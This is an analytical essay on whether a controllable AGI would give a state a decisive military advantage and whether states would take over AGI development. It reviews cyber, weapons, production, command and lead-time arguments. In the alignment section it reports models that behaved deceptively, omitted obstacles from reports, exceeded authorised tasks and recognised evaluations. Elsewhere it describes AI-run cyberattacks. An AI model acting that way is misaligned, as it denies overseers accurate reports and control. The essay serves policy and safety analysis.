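# Would a well-aligned AGI give the country that builds it a decisive military advantage, and who would build it as a result?

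## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Proponents of the decisive-advantage argument in AI policy and strategic studies hold that the first country to build a controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI) could overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Some therefore conclude that once governments see this, they will fund, direct or take over the development of AGI, which private companies lead today. The claim about military power and the claim about who builds AGI could each be right without the other.

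### Terms

AGI here means an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of that work. People already dispute where AGI begins. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it declared "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios cautioned that it was not yet clear how well the model could handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

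A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. How large a gap in ability that represents depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead may mean a slightly better model when progress is slow, but a much better one during an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

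A decisive military advantage is superiority so great that its holder could defeat or disarm any rival, including a nuclear power, without suffering more damage than it would accept. The last condition is the hardest to meet. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that the United States might ultimately prevail in an all-out war with China, yet will not risk the destruction of a major American city to do so. Being able to win such a war is therefore not enough to give a country a decisive advantage.

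Many impressive weapons would fall short of this standard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from "strategic monopoly". Only a strategic monopoly would meet the standard used here. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue adversaries and project power widely, but nuclear deterrence would stay intact. The paper's examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a strategic monopoly would have upended the nuclear balance, and its rivals would survive only at its discretion.

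### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". He considered both whether the frontrunner in AI would gain such an advantage and how large the successful project would be in the same chapter.

The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says that such an advantage depends on its setting. A technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The entry also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A country able to destroy all its rivals could therefore still be unable to rule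 or disarm them.

Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to states. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He expected those with superintelligence to completely dominate those without it, and concluded that the United States had to build it before China did.

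Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a milder version that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", an allusion to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman cite him alongside Aschenbrenner as a source of the case for racing, though superiority is weaker than dominance and need not include the power to disarm a nuclear state. By the end of 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years and might be the most serious national security threat in a century (reported in Fortune, 2026).

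### The premises

Spelled out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. The AGI obeys its owner. It reliably does what those in charge of it intend.
2. It greatly speeds up weapons research, arms production or military operations.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the owner to turn that speed into usable forces, and to use them.
4. Those forces overcome nuclear retaliation. The owner can find, destroy, disable or block enough of a rival's nuclear weapons that it would accept the damage from the rest.
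5. Political leaders come to believe that premises 1 to 4 hold, or that they might.
6. Because they believe this, leaders bring the development of AGI under state control.

Premises 1 to 4 concern military power, and premises 5 and 6 concern who builds AGI. Governments' beliefs about the military advantage connect the two groups, and those beliefs can be wrong in either direction. A government might launch a vast state project to gain an advantage that physics, geography or a rival's submarines would prevent. Or the advantage might be real, but ministers might see AGI as just another useful technology and leave it to the market.

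Premise 6 also does not follow automatically from premise 5. A government convinced that AGI would be decisive could instead buy access from companies, obstruct its rivals or negotiate. Katzke and Futerman grant the military premises for the sake of argument and conclude that informed states should prefer mutual restraint, because a race would be ruinous if those premises were true.

The four military premises must all be true, so moderate doubts about each can make it unlikely that they all hold. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and the premises are not independent, because a fast intelligence explosion would make premises 2, 3 and 4 all more likely. That is why people who accept the argument treat the speed of the explosion as so important.

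*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of people who expect a decisive advantage, and calls it the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI systems first take over most of the work of improving AI. The leader's advantage then compounds, so even a small lead grows until no rival can catch up. Next, the leader uses its AI to develop military technology such as autonomous drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and defences against nuclear weapons. Once it can easily neutralise its opponents, or credibly threaten to, it uses that power to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its dominance permanent.

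Holders of the other two doctrines in their taxonomy dispute the claim at different points. Holders of the "extinction doctrine" broadly agree about the pace and power of AI but expect humans to lose control of it, so they reject premise 1. Holders of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. They may accept a modest form of premise 2, but they deny that it leads to a decisive result. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these categories.

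### Why alignment is a premise

A country can't depend on an AGI it doesn't control. The AGI might design superb weapons, but no military could base its plans on them, and the system would become more dangerous to its own country as it grew more capable. Katzke and Futerman derive this danger from the same premise as the case for a decisive advantage. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to beat the armed forces of a great power must also expect it, once out of control, to threaten the existence of the state that built it.

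"Well-aligned" can mean two things. An obedient AGI does what those in charge intend, whatever that is. An ethically aligned AGI acts on values its developer has trained into it, and it may refuse an order that conflicts with them. The argument requires an obedient AGI. The distinction hardly matters for most work, but it would matter very much if a government ordered a surprise attack on another country's nuclear forces. An AGI with a firm aversion to mass killing might refuse to plan the attack, or refuse to do the earlier research once it recognized the purpose.

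Obedience of that sort also creates a danger inside the country, because rulers currently have to consider that soldiers and officials might refuse orders. *Situational Awareness* describes a dictator whose robotic army and police are "perfectly obedient", so he no longer has to fear coups or popular uprisings. Aschenbrenner meant this as a warning about authoritarian states, but the same mechanism could apply in other states. Amodei raised a related worry in his January 2026 essay, which The Decoder reports as a concern about too few "fingers on the button".

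AI companies already limit what customers can order their models to do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For that reason, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and at first reserved its most advanced cybersecurity functions for selected testers. A defence ministry that wanted the unrestricted version would need the company's consent, or power over the company. A state may want control of the developer because the developer decides what the system will refuse, which gives premise 6 some support apart from money or secrecy.

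Refusals would not remove the whole advantage. An ethically aligned AGI that declined to attack might still be willing to automate factories, improve sensors or work on missile defence, and each of those could shift the military balance. Its refusals would also weaken the argument only for as long as its owner could not, or would not, remove them. Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be able to do that by training it further.

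Developers cannot yet count on either kind of alignment. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's internal tests, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised, without checking back for instructions.

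Part of the trouble was a trade-off between persistence and staying within permitted limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A military owner would want both qualities, especially when an enemy created the obstacles.

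OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, after an effort to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Some of the problem remained. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes the tests less reliable, since a system that behaves well during a test may behave differently elsewhere.

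These faults are in commercial products, and later systems may be more reliable. OpenAI caught the ones in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and plans to train later models from the same base, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. But such faults would be especially dangerous in the military use that the argument depends on. A commander who tries to disarm a nuclear power has to know which launchers survived, and an agent that omits obstacles from its reports could hide that. An agent that exceeds its authority could start a war that its owner meant only to threaten.

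### AGI or superintelligence?

The argument is often described as being about AGI, but its boldest claims concern superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness*, AGI is the automated researcher that sets off an intelligence explosion. The decisive advantage comes later, from billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human, that compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991.

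Katzke and Futerman focus on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for a decisive advantage. They argue that a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and the first country to build it may not be the one that spreads it best. Several narrow systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, might bring similar economic gains. If the technology spread gradually, as industrial technology did in the Industrial Revolution, other states could develop and adopt their own and keep rough military parity. To be decisive, they argue, superintelligence must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. Gradual improvement would be enough only if one state continued alone and unimpeded, which they consider unlikely.

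The first condition may be stricter than necessary. The advantage depends on how quickly the leader's capability rises compared with how quickly others can copy it or interfere, so a steady climb over two years might be enough against a rival that needs five years to respond. Aschenbrenner similarly writes that a decisive advantage requires no "godlike" advances. He also admits that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow things down.

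AGI at roughly human level would still be formidable if a state could run many copies of it. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", and a state with such a workforce could assign far more engineers to a weapons problem than any ministry employs today. But the size of that workforce depends on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both how capable a country's AI systems are and how many AI chips it has to run them. A rival with slightly weaker systems and more chips might do just as much work. Without a jump to superintelligence, the contest looks more like ordinary industrial competition, and building AGI first is worth much less.

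Katzke and Futerman argue that the rapid growth in capability that would make an advantage decisive is also the condition in which the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. Such growth therefore strengthens premises 2, 3 and 4 but weakens premise 1. Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger and argues that a comfortable lead would let the front-runner slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure it can trust its systems. But slowing down would shorten the lead that premise 3 requires.

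## How could AGI be turned into military power?

An AGI is software in a data centre, so it gives its owner a military advantage only when it changes what armed forces can find, hit, build or decide. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that this could happen in two ways. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", a single capability that gives whoever has it first a large and perhaps decisive edge. Or it might bring a "systemic shift", in which armed forces' adoption of AGI at scale would change, for example, the balance between hiding and finding, or between a few precise weapons and a mass of cheap ones.

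Building AGI first matters most if it leads to a wonder weapon. In a systemic shift, the country that uses AGI best gains most, even if another country built it first. Mitre, of the research organisation RAND, thinks the history of military innovation shows that adopting a technology well matters more than making the breakthrough.

### Cyber operations

A wonder weapon is most likely to appear in cyberwarfare, because cyberattacks depend less on the physical world than other uses of force do. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", so thorough that the victim can't strike back in cyberspace, though it might still have its tanks and missiles. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner goes further and suggests that the first superintelligences, even before wide deployment, might shut down older militaries by hacking alone.

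An AGI would search software for unknown flaws, write code to exploit them, and combine the exploits to take control of a network. A state could run many copies at once, but they would still need computing power, a way into the target's networks, and knowledge of military systems that are often secret. Militaries also keep some critical systems physically disconnected from other networks, a precaution called air-gapping. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that an AGI would have no reliable way around air gaps. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did reach Iran's air-gapped enrichment plant at Natanz, but somebody probably had to carry it in on a removable drive.

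The best public measurements of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks are in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and expected models to do better with a higher limit.

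Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections rather than the control systems. A newer version soon did better, completing the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview also became the first model to clear both networks, the article reports.

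Nobody was defending those networks. The model was not penalized for setting off alerts, and the testers had given it access and told it to attack. On a real network, a security team that saw an alert could isolate the affected machine, cancel stolen passwords and look for the intruder elsewhere. The completion rates therefore measure how well a model finds its way through an undefended network, not whether it could stay hidden or recover after being caught. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders. RAND's researchers saw one AI model build on an intrusion that a different model had begun, which saved time and money.

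Disarming a country would also mean breaking into many different networks at about the same time, because the discovery of one intrusion could expose the others. Suppose an AGI had a 60 per cent chance of success against each of ten independent networks. It would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of breaking into all ten at the first attempt. With a 99 per cent chance against each, it would succeed against all ten about 90 per cent of the time. The attacker would therefore need to succeed almost every time, and no public test comes close to measuring that level of reliability.

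State hackers already use AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the attackers got into a small number of the targets. The model also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. This was espionage, and a spy who fails against one target can try another. Disabling an enemy's forces on a chosen day is much harder. Weisiger points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use all its capabilities.

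Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. A country with a lead could fix its own systems first, then attack a rival that had used weaker models and found fewer of the flaws in its systems. How much the leading country gained would depend on how many serious flaws the rival had missed and how quickly the rival could install fixes on military equipment.

### Faster weapons research

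Aschenbrenner illustrates how fast AI-driven weapons research might move by imagining the twentieth century's military advances sped up. Armies that began with horses, rifles and trenches would have tanks within a couple of years, supersonic aircraft and nuclear weapons a couple of years later, and then stealth and precision strike. He expects the most important inventions to be ones nobody can yet imagine.

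Weapons research is partly thought and partly experiment. AGI would speed up the thinking, but someone would still have to make the materials, build prototypes and try them on a test range. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for the limit this sets. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on work that AI makes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

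times faster. Take a ten-year programme in which thinking takes up 80 per cent of the time, and suppose that AGI does the thinking a hundred times faster. The programme as a whole runs about 4.8 times faster and finishes in just over two years. Even instant thinking would only bring it down to two years, because the experiments would take as long as before.

Those numbers are only an illustration, and AGI might shrink the experimental part too, by running more tests in parallel or replacing some with simulations. The United States uses simulations to maintain its nuclear warheads without explosive tests, but those simulations draw on data from more than a thousand past explosions. A new kind of weapon would have no such record. Relying on an untested weapon in a surprise attack would also be risky, which is one reason James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race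 and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AGI could safely disarm a nuclear power.

There is little direct evidence about this route, and forecasts of new weapons have a mixed record. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) collected predictions about electricity from the decades before the First World War. Writers expected destructive electric rays, and the inventor of the Gatling gun claimed that a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. No such rays were developed, but electricity changed war through searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of naval guns. Nuclear fission, by contrast, led to the atomic bomb within a few years of its discovery.

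### Drones and munitions from automated factories

A country with AGI might also win by having far more weapons than its enemy. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI solves robotics, factories could run without human labour and multiply rapidly, until their owner had millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. This route needs the most physical resources, including machine tools, metals, explosives, batteries, chips and a great deal of electricity.

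How fast AGI could expand weapons production depends on how long factories take to double their output. A country that makes one million drones a year needs ten doublings to reach about a billion a year. That takes ten years if output doubles every year, but only two and a half if it doubles every three months. Nobody has yet built an industry that runs and reproduces itself without people, so the doubling time is a guess.

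In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even a very capable AGI might at first be unable to manufacture weapons fast enough for a decisive advantage, because robotics has progressed slowly compared with other parts of AI. Wartime mobilisation shows how much an existing industry can produce. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, which Ding and Dafoe cite as a benefit of electrified mass production, but by then American industry had been adopting electric power for decades.

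The country with the best AI may not have the best factories. Aschenbrenner himself writes that if China can do one thing better than the United States, it is building things. He estimates that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. An American AGI might design a better drone, but Chinese factories using slightly older AI might produce many more drones.

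The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a large army can use up equipment. Both sides have invested in defences against drones, from targeted jamming to simple netting. Weisiger argues that in a war between equals, any system that gives one side a significant advantage becomes the obvious target and so will not survive long on the battlefield. A military with AGI would have to replace its equipment constantly, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

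AI has already helped drones overcome the loss of a radio link. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries. The service said some switched to AI guidance along a planned route when they lost their signal. The preparations, which included smuggling the drones deep into Russia, took about a year and a half.

### Planning and command

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to affect communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics more than weapons. An AGI could compare thousands of plans, keep track of every unit's fuel and ammunition, and revise its orders within seconds. It would need sensors to detect what was happening, communications that an enemy could not cut, and forces able to carry out its orders. Commanders would also have to trust it enough to act on its advice.

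Armed forces already use much weaker systems in this way. The US military uses Maven, which brings satellite images and other data together on one screen and helps staff pick out possible targets. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises to do targeting work with about 20 people. Comparable work took more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025.

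The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The public record does not show what the model contributed. The Georgetown figures are better evidence, but they measure staff size, and a smaller staff does not necessarily win more battles. Weisiger also expects many of the benefits of speed to arrive well before AGI, so a rival with good military AI short of AGI might already have much of what an AGI would add.

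Intelligence also has less effect on an opponent who behaves unpredictably. Suppose that a defender can guard one of two roads and chooses by tossing a fair coin. The attacker wins if it takes the unguarded road. If it takes the first road with probability *p*, its chance of winning is

*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½ = ½

whatever the value of *p*. A genius and a fool do equally well. Game theorists call the defender's method a mixed strategy, and Weisiger argues that wartime opponents quickly learn to act in this way. Even a perfect intelligence would then lose a significant part of the time. It could improve its chances by finding out how the coin had landed, for which it would need spies or sensors. Or it could bring enough force to win on the guarded road.

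Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which an AGI might have identified as Germany's best option but which would still have been a gamble. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army in the Ardennes. Weisiger also expects early military AGI, like today's AI, to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find and exploit.

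### Does the Gulf War show what a technological lead can do?

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He thinks a superintelligence lead of one to three years could open a comparable gap.

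Military scholars have argued about the cause of the coalition's 1991 victory over Iraq since the 1990s. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, agrees that the result was extraordinary. He counts only 240 coalition dead among 795,000 troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war. But he denies that technology alone explains it. The two US Marine divisions mostly had 1960s tanks without the Army's modern armour or thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, against Iraqi units that also fought back. At the US Army's training centre in California, units with the modern M1A1 tank almost always lost mock battles to a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet T-72s, a tank Iraq used in 1991.

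Biddle argues that the gaps in technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles gave no protection, and on a flat desert they showed American gunners where to aim. Forward posts failed to warn the main force of the attack. Many crews were out of their vehicles because they had learned during weeks of bombing that tanks drew fire from the air. Each mistake created the conditions in which a particular coalition technology worked best.

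He tested this idea with computer simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, which the US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses had reconstructed minute by minute. The simulations reran the battle with one side's skill or equipment changed.

| Change from the historical battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
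| Iraqis receive warning but do not dig in | about 2 |
| US tanks have no thermal sights | 16 |
| US forces have neither thermal sights nor air supremacy | 40 |
| US vehicles arrive in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, American losses rose to over 70 per cent of the attacking vehicles, even though the Americans kept all their technology. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Biddle acknowledges that a simulation is not reality, but he finds the same pattern in records of the fighting. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, also gives much of the credit to training, along with equipment, and argues that air power was neither sufficient nor necessary for victory.

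This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's inference. Iraq lost so badly because it was behind in technology and also fought poorly, and a country about to face an AGI-equipped rival may be behind only in technology. But Biddle's results also partly support Aschenbrenner. When the simulated Iraqis corrected only one of their two mistakes, the attackers still destroyed them with almost no losses. A defender facing much better weapons has to make almost no mistakes, which few armies can manage. AGI might also improve the attacker's skill by planning attacks, coordinating units and noticing an enemy's errors within seconds. But the defender's own AI, even if somewhat weaker, might prevent the simplest errors. In Biddle's terms, the danger would be greatest for a country with no advanced AI of its own.

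The coalition had other advantages that a short lead in AI would not provide. Its 100-hour ground war followed a six-week air campaign in which the Iraqis lost nearly half their tanks. Its crews had trained on equipment that was already in service, and 85 per cent of their shots hit at 73 Easting. An army whose AGI had invented better weapons last month would have neither the air campaign behind it nor crews trained on the new weapons. Even the richest military in the world hadn't yet given all its forces its best equipment, as the Marines' old tanks show.

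A battlefield victory may also fail to achieve the political aim. Weisiger notes that the United States did not lack military power in Afghanistan or Iraq but still couldn't impose the kind of government it wanted in either country.

### How quickly could armed forces adopt it?

AI could be widely useful and still change the military balance slowly. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it has many uses and is not a weapon in itself. He thought that if commercial companies kept leading AI development, AI might spread quickly between militaries and narrow the gap between the United States and China.

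Ding and Dafoe accept the comparison with electricity but draw a different conclusion. They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses, and depends on advances in other technologies for its full effect. Such a technology raises military power through many military applications and through higher industrial productivity. Both take decades because organisations have to retrain people, change their structures and invent the things that make the technology useful. Ding makes the corresponding argument about economic power in a 2024 book. According to Wellisz's summary in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), nations rise more by spreading such technologies through many sectors than by dominating a few leading industries.

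The history of electricity fits this account. Inventors had practical dynamos by the late 1860s, but American factories did not electrify rapidly until the 1920s. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, came only in the 1940s.

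Britain had a strong civilian electrical industry and entered the First World War with effective military communications. Russia's electrical industry depended on foreign suppliers, and its army lacked the equipment and skills to communicate securely. As a result, the Germans could read detailed Russian orders at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914. To check that Russia wasn't just behind in general, Ding and Dafoe also compared the two countries' submarines, which are complex weapons but need a much narrower industrial base. Russia came closer to matching Britain in submarines.

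If AI follows the same timetable, they estimate, its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the early 2010s breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind current AI. The advantage would go to countries with many competent AI engineers, and having the best laboratory would matter less. A lead of a year or two would therefore lose most of its value. However, their evidence comes from electricity alone, and they acknowledge that AI differs from it in important ways, such as its capacity for autonomous action.

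An AGI could, by definition, do most of the mental work of training electricians or redesigning a factory, which a dynamo could not do. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100, so the army struggled to keep its experts. A military short of experts could run another copy of its AGI. It could also use AGI to work on the kind of supporting inventions that electricity had to wait for.

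AGI would therefore probably spread through armed forces faster than electricity did. How much faster depends on which of the old delays remain. AGI could write software and training courses in hours, but it couldn't replace a fleet of ships that quickly or make officers give up authority they wanted to keep. Cautious commanders would also insist on exercises before trusting it.

These delays affect the four routes unequally. A small organisation could use AGI for cyber operations without reforming the rest of the armed forces, but a new generation of drones would need factories, supply lines and units trained to use them. Rivals could also adopt AI faster if they had systems of their own. Weisiger expects that well-supplied defensive positions will become even harder to attack if they make good use of advanced AI.

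## How long a lead would be enough, and could it be kept?

All four routes to military power take time, so a lead is worth only what its owner can do before a rival builds the same AI. A simple model shows the quantities involved. Suppose that AI makes military technology advance *a* times faster than usual, and that one country gets this AI *L* years before its rival. When the rival catches up in AI, the leader will have made about

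*a* × *L*

years of ordinary military progress. At ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead is worth five years. A gap of 25 years, about what the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, would take two and a half years to open. The rival would also make some progress in the meantime, so the exact gap is (*a* − 1) × *L*, or four and a half years in the first case.

Nobody knows what *a* would be, but tenfold is a common guess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The paper also quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps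 scaling up. These are judgements about technology in general, and weapons may advance more slowly.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls a lead of one to three years decisive. If military technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, that lead would be worth ten to thirty years, and only the upper part of that range would match the gap in the Gulf. He also writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in an intelligence explosion, but military technology would have to advance a hundred times faster than usual for a three-month lead to be worth 25 years. His argument for such short leads therefore depends less on weapons programmes than on the first superintelligences being dangerous by themselves, for example as hackers.

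Bottlenecks reduce these figures sharply. Suppose half of a weapons programme is research, which AI makes ten times faster, and the other half is building and testing, which AI doesn't speed up. By Amdahl's law, the whole programme runs only about 1.8 times faster.

| Lead | Value at 1.8 times the usual speed | Value at 10 times | Value at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
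| 6 months | 11 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 1.8 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 25 years | 250 years |

At 1.8 times the usual speed, a 25-year gap would take nearly 14 years to open. All these figures are illustrations, and they treat military progress as one quantity, even though a country can be decades ahead in software and no further ahead in submarines.

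Slow fielding, by contrast, postpones the gap without shrinking it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and progresses at ten times the usual speed, and both countries need three years to turn a design into weapons their forces can use. The leader's designs are five years ahead on the day the rival gets its own AGI, but they reach the battlefield three years later. In those three years, the rival could use its AGI to disperse its missiles, design cheap countermeasures or sabotage the leader's factories.

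The model also assumes that the rival has to repeat every step the leader took. If the rival does, the leader stays ahead by five years of ordinary progress, which takes six months at the new speed. A rival that can copy the leader's designs, or go straight to the newest generation, will catch up sooner.

### How large are the gaps now?

According to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), the leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. For a government worried about a foreign power, the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models matters more.

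Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines AI models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure using different tests. In May 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some non-public ones that developers could not have prepared their models for.

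CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. On a public mathematics test, the two were almost level, at 97 and 100 per cent. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

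Other measures make the countries look much closer. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Business Today (2026) reports, declared the performance gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. But a small difference in score can still take months to make up. On Epoch's index, 2.7 per cent would be about four points, or three to four months of progress at the recent rate.

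In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, or building what users see on a web page. Amodei had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink. But skill at front-end coding is weak evidence about the cyber capabilities Amodei was describing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government evaluators, found that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking. That result is a better guide to the military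 lead, because hacking is closer to military use than web design is.

A third comparison is between closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap between them shows how soon a capability might reach every other government, including those with no AI industry. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

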